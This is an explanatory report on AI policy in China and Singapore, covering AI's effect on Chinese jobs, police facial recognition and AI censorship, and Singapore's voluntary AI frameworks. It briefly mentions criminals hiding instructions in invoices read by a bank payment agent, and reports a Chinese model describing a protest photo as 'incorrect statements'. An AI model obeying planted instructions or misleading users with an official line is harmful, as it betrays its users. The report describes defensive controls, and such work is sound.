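More than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). This figure leaves out smaller manufacturers and all service companies. It also doesn't measure how much each company uses AI, so a factory with one smart camera may count the same as one that has reorganised its entire production line. The figure can't be used to judge how close China is to the 70 per cent target, because that target measures something else.

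Researchers have had to measure AI use indirectly. Peng (2024), in *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳*, analysed the text of listed companies' annual reports. Companies may write about AI to please investors or officials, so this method can count mentions of AI as use. In their review of the research, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, the Peking University economists Li and Wang (2026) call for better measurement of actual adoption.

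### Why jobs are the hardest problem

The Party asks people to judge it by both growth and jobs, and AI may raise growth while eliminating jobs. The State Council's employment plan for 2026–2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), begins by saying that employment affects the country's long-term stability. Its minimum requirement is that no risk of large-scale unemployment should materialise.

Youth unemployment is already high. In September 2026, 18 per cent of the urban labour force aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was unemployed, compared with 5.2 per cent of the whole urban labour force, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. The youth rate had fallen 0.9 percentage points since August but was 0.3 points higher than a year earlier.

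China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3 per cent, and resumed about five months later with a new series that left out students. There are good statistical reasons to exclude people who are mainly studying, but the timing suggested that officials also found the high figure embarrassing. This matters for AI policy because a government that wants to slow job losses needs to know about them early.

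China's ageing workforce gives officials one reason to worry less about jobs. Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* reports that policymakers hope AI will make up for the missing workers and create new occupations. This may work for the country as a whole over a decade, but it does little for a graduate who cannot find a first office job this year, since retiring workers may leave vacancies in factories or on building sites.

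### What the evidence on displacement shows

Nobody has a reliable count of Chinese workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Researchers instead compare companies or job advertisements, and their answers differ.

Peng found that listed companies that used AI employed more people, mainly because they became more productive and expanded. This happened only where lower prices attracted many more customers and the company had good technology that suited its work. But companies in the same industry that did not use AI lost jobs, so a researcher who looked only at adopters could report a gain even if the industry as a whole employed fewer people.

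By contrast, Yin's *促进还是抑制* (2024) found that AI replaced more workers than it added at listed companies in Shandong province from 2012 to 2020. Both studies cover listed companies, which are larger than most Chinese employers, and Yin's data end two years before ChatGPT's release. They therefore offer little evidence of how today's language models are affecting office work.

Job advertisements give more recent evidence. In *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, Liu, Zhang and Tian used a large set of online advertisements from 2014 to 2024 to study "flexible" work, which replaces full-time jobs with looser arrangements. They scored each company's exposure to AI, or roughly how far AI could affect its work. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a rise of 1.13 percentage points in the flexible share of advertised jobs, for example from 20 to about 21.1 per cent. For workers with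 little education, low pay and little experience, companies advertised fewer full-time jobs and more flexible ones.

This is probably the most useful Chinese finding because it explains how AI could harm workers without raising unemployment much. Someone who loses a permanent job and starts delivering meals still counts as employed. But advertisements show what companies were looking for, not whom they hired or dismissed, and exposure to AI does not mean that companies were using it.

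Other work suggests that effects will differ between occupations. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Jia and Du (2024) used an urban labour survey and found that professional and technical staff were the most exposed and factory workers less so. They expected little effect on total employment in the short run. However, a January 2026 brief from Liaoning University, *关于促进制造企业人工智能应用并保障就业稳定的对策建议*, describes shrinking demand for labour in manufacturing and a widening gap between good and bad jobs in the sector.

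AI is unlikely to be the main cause of youth unemployment so far. The rate was higher in mid-2023 (though measured by the older method), when few companies had used generative AI for long. Since then, a property slump and falling prices have hurt employers. Advertisements for AI jobs also do not prove that enough new work is coming. Xinhua reports that new AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Maimai rose by 789 per cent in a year, but does not give the starting number.

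### From a ministry's promise to national guidelines

In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee asked for better assessment of how new technology affects employment. On 27 January 2026, the labour ministry announced an official document on AI and jobs, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). In March, Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, proposed assessing how AI applications affect employment, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*. At that time, Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Gulf Times that adopting AI seemed to take priority over dealing with job losses in advance.

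The State Council signed its five-year employment plan on 11 June and published it on 17 June. The previous plan had required more than 55 million new urban jobs. The new one drops that target but keeps a 5.5 per cent ceiling on average urban unemployment, according to Caixin Global's digest. It also tells officials to assess how major policies and projects affect jobs and to use the results when they approve investment. This could slow automation considerably, because officials could act before a company spent the money.

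The plan is weaker on AI itself. According to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs*, the plan orders research into a system that would monitor AI's effect on jobs and give early warning of losses. Bloomberg reported that officials also intend to track industrial electricity use, social insurance records and mobile payments, though these are not in the published plan. Such data could reveal a factory closure quickly but would be slower to show that a company has stopped hiring graduates.

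The State Council's General Office finished its guidelines on AI and employment on 16 October and published them on 23 October. The 18 tasks fall into six areas:

- creating jobs with AI
- making its adoption easier on employment
- improving workers' skills
- improving employment services
- protecting labour rights and social security
- monitoring and responding to job losses

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, called the guidelines an important change. She told China Daily, as relayed by elbalad.news, that China used to let technology advance first and leave the labour market to adapt, but would now coordinate the two from the start.

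### What companies have to do

The guidelines mix instructions to officials with suggestions to companies:

| Measure | What the State Council wants | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-risk assessment | Assessment of AI projects that could significantly affect jobs, in areas with market-access requirements | Instruction, narrow in scope |
| Slower rollout | Caution about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Instruction, with no numerical limit |
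| Priority uses | AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers | Priority, not a ban on other uses |
| Unemployment buffer period | Time and support for workers to move to other jobs during a large rollout | Encouragement to companies |
| Advance notice | Telling affected workers beforehand, as part of the buffer period | Encouragement to companies |
| Monitoring | Special surveys, early warning and plans for large-scale job losses | Instruction to government departments |
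| Help after displacement | Training, job placement and prompt unemployment insurance | Instruction to government departments |

Some news coverage blurs the difference between encouragement and obligation. A summary in NDTV Profit's *Layoffs To Labour Rights* says companies "must" notify affected employees, although the article itself says the State Council encourages them to. In the passages ITHome published, the Chinese text encourages companies to "explore" a buffer period in which they give notice and help people change jobs, but sets no length for it.

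The risk assessment is firmer but covers less than its name suggests. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) explains that it applies to AI projects in areas subject to market-access requirements. In these areas, a business must meet official conditions before it may operate. An operator of driverless taxis would probably be covered, but most companies that buy software for their own offices would not. Local governments will decide much of the rest, because the State Council told them to carry out the guidelines according to local conditions.

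### A factory replaces its inspectors

Suppose a private factory with 400 workers makes plastic connectors for household appliances. Sixty of them inspect the parts by eye. The owner wants to install cameras with AI that would do the work of 45 inspectors, at a cost of 3 million yuan plus 600,000 yuan a year to run. Each inspector costs 90,000 yuan a year in wages and insurance, so the cameras would save

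45 × 90,000 − 600,000 = 3.45 million yuan a year

and pay for themselves in between ten and eleven months. The local government wants more AI in its factories, and machine vision for quality inspection is one of the technologies that MIIT promotes. If the city gives the owner vouchers worth 600,000 yuan, the cameras pay for themselves in just over eight months.

The guidelines' order of priority favours this project only if the factory cannot find enough inspectors or the work is dangerous. Replacing inspectors who had to stand next to hot metal, for example, would count as a good use. As it stands, the project is less favoured, but no rule forbids it.

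The factory is labour-intensive, so a local official might ask the owner to convert one production line at a time. But the official has no figure to enforce and also wants to report another smart factory. A formal risk assessment is unlikely because making connectors probably needs no special market access, and 45 jobs may not count as a significant loss in a large city.

The owner could give six months' notice and keep the inspectors on while they retrain. This buffer period would cost about 2 million yuan in wages, more than three times the value of the vouchers. Unless the government pays part of that cost or customers demand better treatment of workers, a competitor that skips the buffer period will have an advantage.

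Existing labour law goes further. Under the Labour Contract Law, passed in 2007, a company that lays off 20 or more people must explain the situation to the union or the whole staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the local labour office. If it gives new technology as the reason, it must first try to change the workers' contracts, for instance by moving them to other jobs. It also owes them severance pay.

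Afterwards, the local government should offer the 45 inspectors career advice, training and help finding work, and pay unemployment insurance to those who qualify. Their former employer might later hire a few temporary workers to check parts the cameras cannot judge. Liu, Zhang and Tian found this pattern in job advertisements, with flexible workers and AI together replacing full-time staff.

### When a worker challenges the dismissal

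For individual dismissals, the Labour Contract Law lets a company end a contract when a "material change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. Typical examples are earthquakes and forced relocations, but employers have argued that AI also counts as such a change.

Labour arbitrators in Beijing rejected this argument. In representative cases published in 2025, they said that a company's decision to replace a role with AI does not count as such a change, Geopolitechs reports. The reasoning makes sense, because buying software is the company's own choice, unlike an event such as an earthquake. An employer who loses may have to take the worker back or pay twice the normal severance.

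This protection is limited because the decisions come from arbitrators, who hear most Chinese labour disputes before a court does, and do not bind judges in other provinces. The decisions also protect only people who have a contract and are willing to bring a dispute over it. A graduate who was never hired has no case, and neither does a temporary worker whose contract runs out.

It is also odd that the law accepts major technological change as a reason for laying off 20 people when the Beijing arbitrators did not accept AI as a reason for dismissing one. The employment law article *论人工智能时代的促进友好型就业立法* calls for stronger legal protection in both individual and mass layoffs caused by AI.

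### Whether China can control the pace

A factory that delays automation by itself may lose orders to faster competitors, as Peng's results on companies without AI suggest. A strong central government can, in principle, avoid this by slowing the whole industry. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit sees a similar problem in the wider economy. He told Lianhe Zaobao, in *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* (2026), that if every company used AI to cut costs, total demand could fall and leave them all worse off.

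China also has policy tools that many governments lack. Under the June plan, state-owned companies are to take the lead in keeping up recruitment. Officials approve many large investments and can influence where new industries go. Under the October guidelines, for example, eastern regions should develop core AI businesses, while central and western ones take on work such as data labelling and making smart devices, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026). Data labelling may be a poor choice, since AI can increasingly do some of that work.

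So far, however, the government has used its strength mainly to speed up adoption. Central officials set the targets, and local officials gain from the investment. Many of the workers who lose their jobs are migrants who may return to their home provinces, so some of the burden falls on other places. Cai Fang, a leading labour economist, argues in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* for reforms to welfare and to household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's official home. These reforms would help workers who have to move, but they would not slow automation.

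Cai has also argued for influencing the technology itself. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), he rejects the idea that cutting labour is the only way to raise productivity, and wants law and policy to discourage developers from aiming to replace workers. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government information centre, suggested regulating "unnecessary" displacement that brings no social benefit, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. The difficulty is deciding which job losses are unnecessary, since the factory owner would say that cheaper connectors benefit everyone who buys a washing machine.

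The lack of independent unions makes the problem worse. The Party leads the only legal union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, and Chinese law does not protect a right to strike. Our 45 inspectors can give their views through the union, but they cannot choose a rival union or legally stop work to win a longer buffer period. Independent unions would also tell the government about layoffs, which local officials have reason to play down while reporting new AI projects. Unions in democracies can publicise job losses without a ministry's permission, though they do not always slow automation and many workers there have no union.

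It is therefore plausible that such a state can pace automation better in state-owned companies and industries that need official approval, but there is little evidence that it can do so in the private factories and offices where most of the conflict will occur. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, a planning official promised closer monitoring of displacement and better social security. Xu thinks official guidance on layoffs could come later. Such guidance would show more about Beijing's priorities than another monitoring system, especially if a local government then had to turn down an AI project it wanted.

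## China: AI in policing and censorship

Chinese police run facial recognition on street cameras, and censors use software to find and remove forbidden posts. The most detailed study of police purchases found that local forces bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the technology probably made later unrest somewhat less likely. Censors, police and courts have since begun using language models, but the evidence on that use is much more limited.

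### Unrest and police purchases

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether an autocratic government and its AI industry can strengthen each other. This requires AI to help the government keep control, and the government's purchases to help companies innovate.

To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 of these deals. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, they counted the new software that companies must register with the industry ministry.

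The main analysis compares prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from one quarter to the next:

AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a large city always buying more, and the quarter effect removes national trends. β then measures how purchases change after a place has more unrest than usual.

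The estimate of β is about 0.20, with unrest and contracts both measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is about 18.5 events of unrest and 3.5 contracts, so 18 or 19 more events are associated with roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

The correlation between unrest and police purchases of facial recognition does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology. The timing is some evidence that it did, since purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it. Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may keep them at home in one city and not in another. The storm gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition months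 later, so if unrest that depends on the weather is still followed by purchases, the unrest is probably the cause.

This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38. The result depends on how the method randomly splits the data, so the size is less certain than that narrow range suggests. Across 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler result.

### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest

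Troubled places buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI. Their baseline result is approximately

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

where the AI stock is in standard deviations above the average. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.92. In one with a stock one standard deviation larger it is 0.69, or a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the software matters.

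This is weaker evidence than the finding on purchases. In the baseline analysis, the reduction is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it reaches the usual 5 per cent level once the analysis controls for population. Also, while the weather is outside anyone's control, police chose how much AI to buy. Those who bought a lot may also have recruited more informers or put more pressure on local activists, which could explain some of the reduction.

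Some checks count against such explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest, and controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result. News reports may also miss events that the police hide. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

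A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs.

### What police contracts did for companies

Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest in its prefecture. They cannot observe the agency's motive, and some of these agencies may have wanted the AI system mainly to fight ordinary crime.

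Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies that won contracts had not been growing faster than others beforehand, and those without contracts did not seem to suffer.

A police contract brings in money and political connections as well as data. To separate these effects, Beraja and colleagues compared police contractors with companies whose first contract was with another kind of public agency in an equally troubled place. The police contractors still produced nearly ten more products. But the difference fell to about four after adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, and in one version it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers think this adjustment removes part of the real effect,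 since a larger contract pays for more research.

Police contractors were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where very few companies export.

The study counts new products and major upgrades, most of which are incremental improvements rather than scientific breakthroughs. It covers only facial recognition, so it cannot show whether police demand drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

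### From cameras to general-purpose models

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, extended the argument to AI in general in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate. She argues that domestic surveillance gives authoritarian states a built-in advantage because it creates demand for AI and supplies training data. She adds that governments which put AI development first enforce privacy and copyright law loosely and can direct state companies and investment funds towards the technology. Her examples are China and the United Arab Emirates. She concludes that a democracy could not copy the model.

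*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) makes a more cautious version of this argument. It treats surveillance data as a subsidy to domestic technology companies, but weighs that subsidy against the damage that censorship and control do to creativity. Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of AI.

The police have almost ideal data for facial recognition, including many images of the same people in different light and from different angles, along with their names. General-purpose language models learn mainly from text and code, so years of video from a railway station would do little to help them write software or explain a contract. Governments also hold useful text, such as court files and medical records, but it is more useful for specialised models than for general ones.

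Facial recognition companies and developers of general-purpose models also have different customers. Police are natural buyers of facial recognition, and a company that satisfies them can sell a similar product to an airport. Model developers need customers among programmers, offices and ordinary users, many of them abroad, and a reputation for helping the police could put some of them off.

Zhang's point about lenient law applies better to language models, because their developers want copyrighted books and articles. But American companies have also trained models on such material and fought the lawsuits afterwards. Chinese developers' most serious shortage has been computing power, which surveillance does not provide. Her argument is therefore fairly strong for cameras, but it does not explain well who leads in general-purpose AI.

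Repression does create markets for some narrower language products. *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller companies, which must by law remove forbidden content from their platforms. The state also pays for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in those languages. Commercial developers have little reason to build such models because the markets are small, so the models would hardly exist without state funding for surveillance. That funding does not make China's leading models better at science or programming.

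### Language models in censorship, courts and police work

A procurement contract is evidence that an agency wanted a system, and a brochure is evidence that a company hoped to sell one. Neither establishes that the system works or that anyone uses it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 varies a great deal in this respect:

| Activity | Main evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering posts and messages | Users' experience, job advertisements, tools on sale | Routine use of AI, with human reviewers |
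| Giving the official view of political images | Researchers' tests of chatbots | Censorship in the models tested |
| Recommending judgments and sentences | Official pressure on courts to adopt AI | A policy, but not how often judges follow the advice |
| Monitoring minority languages | Development projects and some trials | Intention and early testing |
| Editing police reports on covert operations | Activity on a ChatGPT account | Use by one account |

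Censorship is the best documented of these uses. In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) gives an example from September 2025, when a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality, and the colleague never received it. Another user tried the same phrase, and it didn't arrive either. This is good evidence of automatic filtering in private chats, but not of a language model, since a simple list of banned phrases could have blocked both messages.

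AI now does much of the routine work of censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Ryan and colleagues concluded from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that AI still depends on people for political and cultural judgement. The censorship systems that China exports divide the work in the same way, according to Law's account of leaked documents. Software scores how suspicious users and internet traffic are, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

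Ryan and colleagues also compiled 200 politically sensitive images and tested how Chinese models responded. According to an interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an Alibaba model described a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang as people "holding signs with incorrect statements". An answer like this supplies the official view instead of leaving a gap that a reader may notice, as a deleted post does. Such answers also fit the rules for public chatbots, which penalise refusing too many questions about China as well as giving forbidden answers.

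The government is encouraging judges to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to handle paperwork. The technology company iFlyTek is a major supplier of language-model systems to the police, courts and prisons. Ryan and colleagues warn that AI recommendations could deepen discrimination and make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. This fear is reasonable where courts are not independent, because a judge who departs from the software's recommendation may have to justify the decision to superiors. But it is a forecast, and nobody can tell from a supplier's contracts how many sentences the software has changed.

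The most direct evidence from inside the police came from OpenAI, an American company. In February 2026 it said it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement, a case it described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). According to CyberScoop, the user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and silence critics of China at home and abroad. The user also asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but ChatGPT refused.

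The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, according to Taiwan News. Operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident and forged court documents to try to get social media posts removed. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told Axios that the operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

ChatGPT's documented role in these operations was small. It was used to polish the paperwork, but it did not write the posts that OpenAI traced to the campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that did use ChatGPT to write posts for a covert campaign against new data centres in the United States. Because that campaign was foreign propaganda, it provides little evidence about policing inside China.

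OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and presents its models as a democratic alternative. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the Australian report. Both organizations therefore have reasons to stress the threat. They also have access to different kinds of evidence. OpenAI can see only what people do on its own service, so it would not see an officer using DeepSeek on a police computer.

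### When repression spoils the data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may harm authoritarian governments by hiding their mistakes from them. Democratic governments learn from elections, newspapers and protests, however imperfectly, when a policy is failing. Authoritarian governments suppress much of this information and rely more on statistics, which local officials have reason to falsify. AI trained on these statistics will repeat their errors and make them look objective.

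If police have mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, software trained on their arrest records to find likely troublemakers will send them back to that group, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This can also happen in a democracy, but there the people affected have a better chance of protesting, suing or finding a journalist. In an authoritarian state, officials who share the software's bias may never discover the mistake.

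Automatic censorship could cause a similar problem. Farrell and colleagues cite research from 2013 suggesting that China had been slow to remove online complaints because leaders learned from them what was going wrong. If software deletes a complaint within seconds, fewer people see it. But the software can also keep a copy and count complaints by town and subject, which would give officials more information than before, although it would still miss complaints that people are too afraid to write.

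Some of their evidence is about officials more than AI. After a new disease broke out in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished a doctor who had warned of it and kept news of the outbreak from Beijing, although China had an online system for reporting diseases. Algorithms did not cause this failure, so it supports a narrower claim, that better technology does not help when people are afraid to enter accurate information.

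Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested part of the argument in an experiment using a dataset on Chinese censorship. AI became less accurate at identifying content for removal as the amount of earlier censorship and repression rose. Yang's paper calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the paper's summary.

When people can speak freely, a censorship filter can learn from thousands of openly critical posts. After a few arrests, most critics go quiet, and the rest use puns and nicknames. The filter then has few examples to learn from, and many of those look like harmless chat.

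Adding more of the same data hardly improved accuracy, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely. Law thinks this remedy has limits, because people inside China use coded language that foreign posts often lack. Yang and a co-author point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that free speech abroad supplies data for repressive AI, while censored Chinese text can affect models built in democracies.

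Modern language models probably make the dilemma less severe. They learn from enormous amounts of text from many countries, so a censor can start with a model that already recognises most forms of criticism. The models are less likely to help with new slogans or to reveal what people privately think. The 2018 list experiment suggested that some people in China overstate their trust in the central government, and software that read only their public statements would overestimate that trust.

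Yang's results are compatible with those of Beraja and colleagues because the two studies concern different kinds of information. People can avoid writing a critical post, but they cannot easily hide their faces from cameras. A government may become better at identifying protesters without learning much about why they are angry. If facial recognition prevents a protest over unpaid wages, the central government may miss an early sign that a local government is failing.

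### AI and the survival of the regime

The evidence suggests that facial recognition has made local control in China more effective, but it does not establish that AI keeps the Communist Party in power. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured how often unrest occurred, and most local disputes do not threaten the national government. The Party had also ruled for more than 60 years before the period they studied.

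Surveillance did not prevent the protests of late 2022 either, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose Covid restrictions. Law uses this case to argue that censors can be slow to respond to new forms of protest. This is only one episode, and cameras may have helped police find participants afterwards.

It is also unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper. A Taiwanese institute cited by Law estimated that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic security, which it calls "stability maintenance", in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The smaller number of police recruits after AI purchases suggests some savings, but governments also have to pay for cameras, software and human reviewers.

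AI could matter more in a crisis, when many people protest at once and human censors cannot keep up. But slogans also change fastest in a crisis. Neither study tests how a government performs under these conditions.

### Police use in democracies

Democratic governments use some of the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a 2025 announcement in which the British Home Office promoted live facial recognition as a way to catch "high-harm offenders". Software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it matches.

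The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

Britain has no comparable ban, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force changed its procedures and later resumed using it.

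The ability to challenge the police distinguishes democracies from China more reliably than intent does. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that AI in democracies has also led to racial profiling and wrongful debt collection, but they say democracies cause harm through neglect and China does so by design. However, Chinese police also use cameras against ordinary crime, and a democratic government can deliberately target protesters. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows facial recognition equipment in public places only for public security, which restricts shops more than the police. A resident who thinks the police are using facial recognition to stop protests has no independent court to appeal to.

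## Singapore: voluntary AI guidance beside binding speech law

Singapore has no general AI law, and a company can release a chatbot there without asking the government first. Officials publish detailed advice on using AI safely, and companies can decide whether to follow it. The government is much stricter about what people publish online. A minister can order someone to post a correction, and refusing is a crime.

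### A plan to use AI more than to build it

The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so ministers can expect to carry out plans that outlast a single parliament. They adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, replaced it in 2023 and updated it in May 2026. The civil service pays its senior staff well and has its own engineers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, so officials can test an AI product themselves instead of relying on the seller's claims.

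Singapore still depends on foreign companies for frontier models, advanced chips and much of its investment. "Our advantage does not lie in building the latest frontier models," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in his Budget speech on 12 February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *PM Wong to chair new National AI Council* (2026). He wants Singapore to be the place where companies test and use AI quickly and responsibly. More than 60 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have set up AI centres there. A strict licensing rule might send some of them elsewhere, because Singapore's market of about six million people is too small to keep them there. Singapore also cannot secure its own chip supply, and the American licence rule of November 2026 has made that supply less certain.

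In the same speech, Wong announced a National AI Council, which he chairs. Its other members include ministers responsible for the economy, labour, health and digital affairs, according to Tech Edition's *Champions of AI and Singapore's national blueprint for long-term competitiveness* (2026). The council coordinates research, regulation and investment promotion. This should speed up decisions, but it also means the people who review safety rules want the investment.

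The council oversees four "national AI missions" in industries that make up more than 40 per cent of the economy. The Straits Times' *Work on AI missions has begun, starting with aviation sector* (2026) gives examples of what the government hopes AI will do in each:

- In connectivity, it would help to move passengers and baggage and schedule flights as Changi Airport grows to serve more than 140 million passengers a year.
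- In advanced manufacturing, it would run robots and simulate changes to a factory before anyone makes them.
- In finance, it would detect financial crime and support faster payments across borders.
- In healthcare, it would support diagnosis and help hospitals plan their resources.

The government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and to training researchers from 2025 to 2030, according to the *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). This funds a serious research programme but not a frontier developer.

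The tax incentive is aimed at ordinary businesses. Computer Weekly (2026) reports a 400 per cent deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year in the tax assessment years 2027 and 2028. Singapore taxes each year's income in the following year, so the deduction covers spending in the financial years 2026 and 2027. A profitable company that spends the full S$50,000 can deduct S$200,000. At the 17 per cent corporate tax rate, it saves S$34,000, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. That could persuade a small accounting firm to buy AI software, but it would make no difference to a large bank.

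The government also wants to help about 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual", meaning skilled in both AI and their own profession. AsiaOne's *Deepen use across govt, nurture talent* (2026) adds that a new council of the union congress, the employers' federation and the manpower ministry will deal with AI's effects on jobs. The union congress has worked closely with the ruling party since the 1960s. It is likely to win retraining money for its members and much less likely to fight a government AI project in public.

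### From the first framework to one for agents

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that promotes and regulates the digital industry, writes most of Singapore's AI guidance. Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It released a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 and a framework for generative AI in 2024.

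The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised it four months later, after hearing from more than 60 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Google and Microsoft. These companies can tell IMDA early what goes wrong with agents, but they also have an interest in advice that is cheap to follow.

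Companies do not have to follow the framework. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they are still legally accountable for what their agents do. A company whose agent leaks customer records can face action under the data protection law, whether or not it followed IMDA's advice.

Banks face more pressure. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines for all financial institutions on AI risk, including risk from AI agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls during an AI system's life apply a year later. Breaking an MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but few banks will ignore one, because MAS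 licenses them and considers how well they follow its guidelines when it assesses their risk.

### A payment agent at a bank

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls and tests, and giving users what they need to act responsibly. Suppose a bank offers its business customers an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices. One customer, a wholesaler, receives 200 invoices a day.

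The bank begins by judging how much harm an error could do and how likely one is. Payments score badly on harm, because they involve confidential data and are hard to reverse. The invoices also come from outside, so a criminal could hide instructions in one. The bank therefore gives the agent only the access it needs:

- It can read invoices but cannot change a supplier's bank details.
- It can pay only suppliers that the wholesaler has already approved, up to a daily limit.
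- It has its own identity in the bank's records, linked to a person who is responsible for it.
- It cannot do anything that the employee who authorised it may not do.

IMDA prefers to have such limits built into the computer system. An agent may fail to follow a written instruction not to pay strangers, but it cannot make a payment that the bank's system blocks. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, goes further with its payroll agent. Secure hardware holds the salaries and account numbers, so the agent never sees them. The hardware also blocks any transfer above a ceiling the company sets before each run.

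The second part concerns human approval. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need it, but also warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. If checking a payment takes three minutes, checking all 200 would take ten hours a day. If only 30 of the invoices are for more than S$5,000, requiring approval for those alone would take an hour and a half. The request should be short and make the risk clear, for example by showing that this supplier usually charges half as much.

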